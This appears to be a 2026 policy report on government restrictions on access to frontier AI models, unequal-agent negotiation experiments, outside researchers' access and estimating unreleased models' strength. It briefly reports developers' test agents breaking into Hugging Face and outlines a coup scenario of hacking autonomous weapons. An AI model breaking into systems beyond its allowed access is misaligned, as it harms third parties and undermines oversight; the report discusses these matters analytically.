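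A ban on foreign nationals is easier to apply to a restricted version than to a public one. Anthropic already checks the identity of applicants to its cybersecurity programme, so it could probably exclude foreign nationals from Mythos 5.2 quickly. To enforce the ban on a public version, the developer would in practice have to block everyone unless it had already collected users' identity documents, and collecting them would somewhat reduce every user's privacy.

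Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. A foreign intelligence service can use a stolen American account, while the directive's wording covered people who were making the model safer. The UK's AISI, whose British staff are foreign nationals, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Some of Anthropic's employees were also foreign nationals, and the company could no longer let them use the model while it was trying to fix the problem.

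Customers abroad learned that they could lose access to a model on a Friday evening without notice. Foreign Glasswing partners, some of whom protect power and water systems, then had to wait longer than American partners while Anthropic negotiated with a government that has no obligation to them.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. At the administration's request, it limited the model to customers the government had approved, about 20 at first, and did not name them. The Information reported that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (recounted in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

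OpenAI judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It acknowledged that it could not rule out unforeseen risks, especially when people combined the model with other tools, and gave this as one reason for releasing it in phases. But it said that this kind of government approval process should not become "the long-term default". The model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days later.

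This restriction did much less damage than the ban on Anthropic's models, because OpenAI could plan for it and no existing user lost a service. The selection of customers was harder to defend. The executive order describes developers and officials choosing partners together under a framework that agencies had until August to write, but officials were already approving customers in June without any published criteria. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained: "No law. No process. No oversight." A company that wanted Sol and didn't get it couldn't find out whether the government had rejected the company or OpenAI had never proposed it.

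### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself, so many observers expected to read it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

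The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some smaller ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours big companies, and noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A small developer that can't read the rules can't plan for them, while its larger competitors had a chance to comment on the draft.

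The secrecy also soon led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit in early September, along with criticism from the non-profit Protect Democracy. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers and who has access to it.

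There was less public information about the government's testing in general. In June, a senator wrote about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing the results of its frontier model tests (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

#### Did it apply to the autumn models?

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review before releasing it on 3 September, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had asked for no changes, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Brockman called the review part of a "standard testing process" but would not explain how it worked, because he was afraid of misstating the details. OpenAI did not mention the review in its published safety overview of Astra.

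The public therefore knows that officials looked at the model and had no objections, but not what they tested, how long they took or whether the NSA had formally designated Astra a covered model. This does little to help a customer judge how safe the model is.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's autumn models went through the same process. In June the company promised designated officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for government testing. By September it was coordinating with the government over who could have access to Mythos 5.1. Some kind of review therefore seems likely, under the framework or alongside it.

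The government's methods have varied a good deal from one model to the next:

| Model | What the government did | Basis | Customers with access at first | Wait for general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Barred foreign nationals | Export controls | None after the shutdown | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals | Export controls | None for 14 days, then over 100 US organisations | Still restricted |
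| GPT-5.6 Sol | Requested a limited release and approved customers | Informal request | About 20 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed the model before release | Voluntary framework | Selected businesses | Planned to be a few days |

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The order rules out a mandatory licence, and nobody has reported the government blocking a release under the framework. But when the controls on Fable 5 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove noted that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the sale. A large American developer would take a considerable risk by refusing a review, so Conner's description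 is fair for such companies. A real licensing system, however, would normally have published criteria and a route of appeal.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Commission can evaluate powerful models only once they are on the market, as Constantin explains, so it had no power to test Astra before the launch. If the US government keeps a model within American organisations, the Commission presumably can't examine it at all, even though attackers might use a similar one against European hospitals.

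The UK has influenced access mainly through expertise. AISI tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5 with the developers' cooperation, and publishes some of its results. This gives British officials valuable early knowledge of what the models can do. But it depends on American companies continuing to give them access, and may now depend on the US government too. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond.

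Since 2023, China's interim rules on generative AI have required companies whose public services could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Those rules are largely about what a chatbot may tell people, whereas the American measures of 2026 are about who may use a model to break into computers. A system could easily pass one kind of check and fail the other.

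### Governments' mixed motives

Ball's main argument against letting a government control access is that governments don't always want software to be secure. A company that maintains a program wants to find and fix its flaws, but an intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret to use for spying or attacks. Criminals have the same incentive, but governments are the only legitimate actors that do. Ball argued that if alarm about Mythos led to state control over who may use it, the decision would pass to a party with a reason to use Mythos to make the world less secure.

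The United States has an official procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw that the government has found or acquired. When they keep a flaw secret, a software company with Mythos might discover and fix it, and the government would lose a tool. Ball would happily accept that loss, partly because rival states may already be exploiting some of the same flaws.

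He wrote this a month before the executive order, which makes his concern more concrete because it lets the director of the NSA, itself an intelligence agency, decide which models need a review. The NSA also wants to use these models. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use that access, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency also hopes to acquire the best AI technology faster.

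Thirty days is plenty of time to look for flaws, since Anthropic found thousands with Mythos Preview in a few weeks. The order provides for limits on how the government may use a model during early access but leaves them to the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use this time to search for flaws it could exploit, or whether it has to report the ones it finds.

The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find and confirm vulnerabilities and distribute patches, which works against keeping flaws secret. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ended within three weeks, which would be surprising if officials were trying to hoard models. So far there is good evidence that the government has a motive to keep flaws secret, but no public evidence that it restricted a model for that reason.

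#### Why public authorities might still decide

Companies also have mixed motives. They earn money by releasing models, compete to release them first, and choose which security firms get tools that competing firms lack. If a company misjudges a model, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Ball himself argues that markets and lawsuits often handle rare catastrophes badly, and that such catastrophes often require deliberate regulation. Voters can't remove OpenAI's management as they can a government, and officials may know about planned attacks that they can't describe to a company.

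The companies' record in 2026 strengthens this case. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic confirmed that its own models had done something similar three times. Even during the ban, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a fair and transparent process set by law.

It is also unclear whether an agency could do the work well. Ball put CAISI's annual budget at under $10 million and wrote that the White House had fired the centre's newly hired director for having come from Anthropic. He worries about such political interference as much as he does about secrecy, and he asks readers from each party to imagine the other party controlling which models the public may use.

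Ball wanted a state role with clear limits. He suggested that the government should not delay a model over cybersecurity abilities that the best open-weight model already has, since anyone can download the open-weight model. By that standard, what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 would not have justified the June ban if Kimi K2.7 could indeed do the same. Officials would have needed evidence that the researchers' technique drew out more dangerous abilities.

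## Measuring what people without access lose

Ball's standard concerns what a restriction keeps from attackers. Restrictions also harm people who would have used the model harmlessly, and their loss is hard to measure because they never see what a better model would have done for them. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that set a strong AI model against a weaker one. These experiments did not use restricted versions of models, so they show what effects a gap in ability can have, which may differ from the effects of the 2026 restrictions.

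### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a small classified-ads market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, with Claude doing all the trading. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. A copy of Claude then acted as each person's agent, with $100 to spend. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. In the main market they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned.

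Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, including the main one, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Because assignment was random, Opus users should not have had better things to sell than Haiku users.

The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

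| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price across all runs was about $20, so Opus was worth 12% or 13% on each deal. People in the main market made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At those volumes, the cost of having Haiku would be roughly:

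2.7 × ($2.68 + $2.45) ≈ $14 per person

The price estimates are less reliable than the difference in the number of deals, because the models were randomly assigned but the trades were not. If Opus agents were better at spotting promising trades, the price estimates overstate how much better they haggled. Some individual price gaps were large, though. In one run Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in another Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

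When one person in a trade gets a better price, the other gets a worse one. If everyone had used Haiku, nobody would have lost money to a colleague with a stronger agent. The deals that Haiku agents missed could be a loss to both sides, unless Opus agents made those deals first.

#### Why people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Anthropic also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each run. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result.

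The seller could reasonably have thought either $38 or $65 was a fair price for the broken bike. People saw the results of all four runs when they filled in the survey, but they didn't know that the model had varied. A loss of about $14 spread over several deals is also easy to miss when the goods differ from run to run. Someone might sensibly prefer the run in which they got a book they really wanted, even if they overpaid for the book.

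The survey was also too small to show that people couldn't tell the difference. With 28 people, the split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to be significant on a standard test. The 17 to 11 result is consistent with nobody noticing a difference or with a fair number of people noticing one. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes Claude, trading with colleagues and using money the company had given them. One asked his agent to be nice. A professional seller would have much more reason to exploit a weak agent. But buyers in an ordinary market can compare prices elsewhere, and people spending their own savings would probably check what their agent was doing.

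### Other contests between unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and real estate at realistic prices. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. To estimate how much money a weak agent costs its user, they used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Buyers with a weak agent paid up to about 2% more, while sellers with one received 9.5% less on average and 14% less with GPT-3.5.

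This comparison used only the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed, and the models are now old. The weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with haggling. The smallest Qwen model exceeded its buyer's budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

A stronger model doesn't always win, however. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when the roles were reversed. But Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, was the weakest seller against other companies' models and kept only 27% of the gains from trade. Someone who buys the most capable agent on general benchmarks may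 still get a poor negotiator.

It is unclear how much users can make up for a weaker model with better instructions. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. But Liang and Xu found that telling agents how costly delay would be affected how the two sides split the gains far more than the model's capability did. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Alex Imas and colleagues in which people wrote their own agents' prompts, and the results varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly. If skill with prompts matters that much, people with equal access to a model could still get quite unequal results.

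*Agentic Inequality* (2025) uses its title to mean the gaps in power that arise when people differ in whether they have AI agents, how good those agents are and how many they can run. The number of agents could matter as much as their quality. A landlord with a thousand agents can bargain with every tenant at once, while each tenant may have only one agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether this inequality would be worse than what exists now, and points out that agents could also protect people from the online platforms that have power over them. Possible remedies include a basic agent service for everyone and a credential system to ensure that agents deal only with others of similar ability.

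These experiments are more relevant to the price of AI than to vetting. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were both publicly available, so any Haiku user who could pay for Opus could have switched. Haggling over a bike also should not trigger a safety classifier, so Fable 5.2 should negotiate as well as Mythos 5.2. A buyer would have more to fear from a company that used a much stronger unreleased model for its own trading, but nobody outside the company could measure the effect.

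### Firms with and without Mythos

Project Glasswing comes closer to testing restricted access itself, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some large technology companies while its terms of service barred others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of disclosed software vulnerabilities to compare 13 US organisations that had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not.

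Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the excluded firms, an increase of about 36 vulnerabilities per firm per month. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact vulnerabilities. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, unlike the volunteer projects that struggled with Glasswing's findings.

Anthropic chose the partners, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. Mosk checked whether China had tightened its rules around the launch. If it had, Chinese firms should have published fewer of their own flaws, but they published more. He also made a comparison with large firms outside China, but had to end it in May because Anthropic then expanded the programme without naming the new members. The partners also had free credits, so the increase may not all be due to Mythos. The same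 problem affected Epoch AI's count.

It is less clear that approved firms suffered fewer attacks. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, and the firm then discloses 2,500 without any change in the number of attacks:

- Before: 14 ÷ 1,000 = 1.4%
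- After: 14 ÷ 2,500 = 0.56%

The share falls by 60% even though attackers have exploited just as many flaws. Mosk's result is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that the firms became safer. His data don't show whether users installed the fixes. They also don't cover sales or profits, so they can't show whether approved firms won customers from excluded ones.

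The excluded firms got some unexpected help from outside researchers, who did not have Mythos either. Many large companies pay these researchers bounties for reporting flaws. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. They may still have earned less, since these figures cover flaws and not bounty payments.

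Excluding a firm from access also harms people outside its home country. Lenovo sells laptops worldwide, and its European customers have as much reason as its Chinese ones to want flaws in those laptops fixed.

#### When the developer is also a competitor

A developer can gain an advantage over its own customers too. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to its AI model and also sells an app that competes with its customers' apps. In the model, the company gives rivals a worse service than it gives its own app when:

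α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the profit from winning customers. It depends on how much of an app's quality comes from the AI model (α), the company's profit margin on its own app (m), the app's market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the revenue at risk if rivals leave. It depends on the price rivals pay for access (p), the chance that a rival is in the market (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to quality (η) and the quality of service the rival gets (q). The company has more reason to favour its own app when the app is very profitable, and less when rivals can easily switch to another supplier.

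Besanson treats a restricted version as a separate and longer-lasting way to disadvantage rivals, because competition between ordinary models doesn't erode the advantage it gives. Anthropic's security product got Mythos 5 while partners' tools still lacked it, which is the kind of case that should worry a regulator. But the theory shows only when a company would profit from such behaviour. It also assumes a single dominant supplier, whereas security firms can turn to OpenAI too. Some of the values Besanson uses for real companies are his own judgements.

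Two months after Glasswing began, Tanabe (2026) likewise warned in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* that a two-tier system could create gaps in competitiveness. Mosk's study has since confirmed a gap in finding vulnerabilities, but there is still no similar evidence for ordinary commercial performance.

### Outside safety researchers

AI safety researchers who don't work for a developer may want access to a model for two different reasons. Some want to study it, for example to find out whether it deceives people or could help someone build a weapon. They often need a version with few safeguards, and sometimes they need to retrain the model or examine its activations. Others want to use it as an assistant, to write code or analyse results for research that may have nothing to do with that model. They need a reliable, affordable version with enough capacity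 to run it all day.

Being allowed to study a model doesn't necessarily help with everyday research. A testing organisation might get a few weeks with an unreleased model to look for dangerous abilities, under terms that forbid any other use. Its staff would still use the public version to write their own software. Conversely, a team could have unlimited use of Fable and still not be able to find out what it does without its safeguards.

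Developers have more readily recognised the need for study. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, says it had access to GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before its release.

Access to use the models has received less attention. Glasswing chose organisations by how much harm an attack on their code could do, so a small safety research group would not qualify, however useful its work. The later verification programmes are for security professionals and biologists. Fable's safeguards also cover frontier AI development, but neither category fits someone whose experiments resemble that work.

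In the summer, some researchers using Fable 5 had requests blocked when they mentioned training a model from scratch, even a toy one. At least one other researcher did a large amount of work on the internals of small models without a single block. Security safeguards interfered with research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, because such experiments often involve simulated attacks. These are individual reports, and nobody seems to have measured how much research time was lost to the blocks.

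Delays could become more costly if AI starts to speed up research a great deal. Suppose the speed-up that researchers get from the best model doubles every *d* months, and outsiders always get models *L* months after the developer's staff:

Outsiders' pace as a share of insiders' pace = 2^(−L/d)

| Time for the speed-up to double | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% | 71% |
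| 3 months | 50% | 25% |

The doubling times are invented, and the formula assumes that research speed depends only on the model. In practice, a team short of ideas, staff or computing power would gain less from a newer model. But the arithmetic shows why a delay that hardly matters now could leave outsiders far behind later, when they would most need to check the developers' work.

Giving researchers fuller access also has risks. Someone who can retrain a model may be able to remove its safeguards, and access to its internals could expose trade secrets. But a developer already takes similar risks with its own employees, and giving access to a few dozen vetted researchers would add much less risk than a public release.

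### Citizens and the concentration of power

The argument about citizens mainly concerns what the owners of a better model could do to them, and less the benefits each citizen would get from using it. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), published on the website of the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, objects that the best models, the largest computing clusters and many of the best researchers are becoming concentrated in a few closed companies. It compares this to the early internet, which telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to close. In this account, the internet stayed open because of decisions that particular people made at critical moments.

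The history shows that today's arrangement is a choice. It is a weaker argument for publishing everything, because a frontier model, unlike a network protocol, could write working exploits for anyone who downloaded it.

The most serious version of the argument concerns coups. People trying to seize power illegally have usually needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. Forethought, a research organisation, lists exclusive access to powerful AI as one of the main risk factors for coups. A small group with AI that could plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone else's might need less of that help. In one scenario, plotters hack into autonomous weapons and disable or take over enough of them that forces loyal to the government can't respond.

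The argument needs several steps, and the evidence gets thinner as it goes on.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A few organisations have AI abilities that others lack | Independent tests of Mythos Preview, and the restricted versions since then |
| The difference gives them an advantage | Measured for finding vulnerabilities, and for haggling between some models |
| The advantage lasts | Doubtful where rivals catch up within months, unknown for unreleased models |
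| The advantage becomes control over markets or institutions | Mostly theory, such as Besanson's model |
| A small group uses that control to seize power | Conjecture |

Strong evidence for the early steps can't establish the later ones. Mosk's firms found more bugs in their own products, which is far short of controlling a government. The autonomous weapons scenario also assumes that armed forces rely on such systems far more than they do now. Still, direct evidence of the last step would probably be an actual coup, so waiting for it would be a poor plan.

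The step about lasting advantage is worth watching because it can be checked sooner. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some people concluded that the public would never again have the strongest model. Since then, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have all gone on general sale, after waits ranging from a few days to nine weeks. The public still can't use those models for the most dangerous purposes, and it can't know what the companies have kept for themselves. But the prediction looks too pessimistic for most of what people do with AI, since Fable's safeguards rarely intervene.

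The loss is therefore very uneven. Someone who uses Fable to write letters or build a website loses almost nothing, while a biologist whose whole field falls within the safety margin may get little benefit from the newest model. A person who can afford only a small model could lose more because of price than because of any vetting programme.

#### Whether open release would spread power

Releasing the weights of the strongest models would let excluded firms and researchers use them without anyone's permission. It would also weaken a developer's ability to favour its own products, and a government could not switch the models off for foreigners. Running a very large model would still take expensive computers, so people with more money would keep part of their advantage.

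If a model's weights were released openly, attackers could download them and remove the safeguards, including anyone planning a coup from outside the government or the AI companies. Open release therefore gives many more groups the means to do serious damage, while exclusive access gives a few organisations a large advantage over everyone else. Which is worse depends a lot on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. If most important software had few flaws left and users installed fixes quickly, open release would be much less dangerous, and restricting public access would be harder to justify.

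Citizens can also benefit from a model they aren't allowed to use, because they install the security fixes that vendors make with it. An open release would hurt them if it let criminals find the same flaws first. They have less reason to support a restriction when the companies with access don't fix the flaws they find, or when their hospital runs software from a company without access.

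## Estimating from outside how strong unreleased models are

Anthropic publishes scores for Mythos 5.2, so people without access can see how well it performs. Unreleased models usually have no published scores, but outsiders can roughly estimate how far ahead a company's private models are. They can use dates, the results the company chooses to announce, its general statements, and reports from evaluators who had early access.

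### What people inside a company know

Staff can try a new model on their own work months before it goes on sale. They see its failures as well as the successes the company announces, and they can see what it does without safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model used inside a company may have different safeguards, tools and permissions from the version customers get. By contrast, someone outside the company who gives Fable a hacking task learns mostly about Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers it.

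Insiders may also get better work out of a model because they know which tools to connect to it, how to divide up a long task and when an answer is worth more computing power. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 59% of Anthropic's staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Some of this difference probably comes from the kind of work Anthropic's staff do, since today's models are especially good at programming.

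But employees know less than outsiders might think. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders note that staff mostly learn their own company's secrets and have to wait for a competitor's like everyone else. Companies also keep some projects secret from their employees. Even the people who built ChatGPT did not foresee how the public would react to it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 surprised many employees of American AI companies.

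Buck estimated the advantage of inside information by imagining a choice between a job at a frontier company, with all the private information that came with it, and a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise know *n* months later. Judging only by how much the information would help him make AI go well, he would be indifferent at about *n* = 2.5. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

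Buck's number does not measure how far ahead the hidden models are. He thinks the most important private information is about how companies train models to be safe and how trustworthy the people in charge are, followed by knowledge of capabilities and then technical secrets. He also hears a lot from friends at AI companies, so someone who relies on the news would be further behind. His number leaves out the advantage of using the newest models, which may be worth more to a researcher than knowing about them.

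### Evidence from dates, results and testers

#### When a model was trained

Outsiders can compare when a company trained a model with when it released it. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI still had to train GPT-4 to answer questions usefully and then test it, so its staff did not have the finished model for all seven months. But they could probably tell by August 2022 that it was a big improvement.

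It is even less clear when OpenAI started work on o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The project behind it, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released a preview in September 2024. OpenAI therefore kept an important method secret for at least ten months, but whatever it had at the start was probably much weaker than o1.

Outsiders often learn a model's training dates only after its release, if at all, so these dates are a better guide to past leads than to the present one.

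#### Results from unreleased models

Companies sometimes announce what a model has done long before they release it. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. GPT-5, released in August, was a different model. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported that the model had reached gold level on the same problems. This suggests that OpenAI was about four months ahead of DeepSeek, although the problems and their solutions had been public since the summer.

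OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart, among *n* points on a flat surface, grows only very slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

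The proof is good evidence that the model was strong. Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked it, and OpenAI described the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. But one success doesn't show how reliable the model is. OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems and did not say in the announcement how many the model failed to solve. A model with only a 2% chance of solving each problem would have an 87% chance of solving at least one of 100.

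A company can also spend far more computing power on one answer than most customers would. OpenAI helped outsiders account for this by publishing how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company withheld the model's original output and published a rewritten summary of the reasoning behind the proof.

The announcement gave no release date for the model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available seven weeks later, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra 15 weeks after the announcement. Outsiders can't tell whether either is the model that found the proof or a descendant of it.

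In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with the help of a non-public Anthropic model, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem shows that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. That system may have contributed to the result, which makes it harder to judge the model alone.

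Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*. If the startup had an early copy of the 5.2 model, the public could use a version of it within days of hearing about the proof. But the startup may have used a stronger model that Anthropic still hasn't released.

#### What companies say

A company may describe a private model in general terms without publishing results. It has reason to exaggerate the model's abilities if it wants customers or investors, and to understate them if a higher rating would require stricter safeguards.

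Even a developer's honest statement about its model may rest on little evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had scored close to the maximum on most of the company's tests of how well it works alone. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Those employees had used the model and may well have been right, but an outsider who reads only the conclusion could easily assume that it came from measurements.

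#### What early testers find

Evaluators with early access can test a model themselves, so their reports are usually better evidence than a company's own claims. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, for example, gave the public an independent measure of its hacking skills well before Fable 5 came out. But evaluators see only the models a developer chooses to show them, often shortly before a launch, so even a good report can't rule out that the developer has a stronger model.

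#### Why the waits look shorter

The known waits seem to have become much shorter since 2023. The start of the wait for Mythos Preview comes from Buck and Anders, who note that Anthropic published the model's results a month after staff began using it.

| Model | Earliest known date | Same or possibly comparable public model | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining finished about August 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 months |
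| o1 | Project existed by November 2023 | o1 preview, September 2024 | 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announced July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 4 months |
| Mythos Preview | In use inside Anthropic about March 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 months |
| OpenAI's unit distance model | Announced May 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in July or GPT-6 Astra in September | 7 or 15 weeks |
| Model behind the Aaronson-Ambainis proof | Proof announced early November 2026 | Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Days |

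Part of this trend comes from measuring the waits from different starting points. The wait for GPT-4 starts at the end of pretraining, whereas the waits for the mathematics models start when somebody announced a result. By then, staff could have been using the model for months. Mythos Preview is the best recent case because its wait starts when people at Anthropic began using it, although most of its training was done before then.

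The table also leaves out every model that a company has kept private and never mentioned, so it could look the same even if companies had been holding back their best models for years.

### Converting months into capability

How much a three-month lead matters depends on how quickly models are improving. The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI estimates. If the unreleased models follow the same trend:

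Lead in points = 14 × lead in months ÷ 12

A four-month lead then equals about 5 points, and a six-month lead about 7. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 four months later, so a four-month lead would be like a company's staff having GPT-5.2 Pro while its customers had GPT-5.

The choice of starting date hardly affects this result. Epoch AI earlier estimated the pace at about 15 points a year since April 2024, which makes a four-month lead worth about 5 points.

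#### Why this is only a rough guide

The formula assumes steady progress, but models improve in jumps. In early 2026, open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The formula converts that lag to a gap of about 5 points, but Epoch AI measured a gap of 8.

A lead can grow in points while staying the same in months. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151, about 7.5 points behind the best closed model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 11 points. Closed models had first passed 151 in November, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on both dates. Similarly, a company's lead might grow by several points on the day it finishes training a private model, while an outsider measuring the lead in months would see no change.

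GPT-4 was a much bigger jump. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 on a version of GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had already pretrained GPT-4. The original GPT-4 scored 126 on the ECI, 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. For a seven-month lead, the formula would give only 8 points, or 3.5 at the slower pace of 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without o1's kind of reasoning.

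The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the 5 points that a four-month lead is supposed to represent. Epoch also revises its estimates as it adds results, and has scored GPT-5.5 Pro at both 159.4 and 161.7, a difference of about two months of progress.

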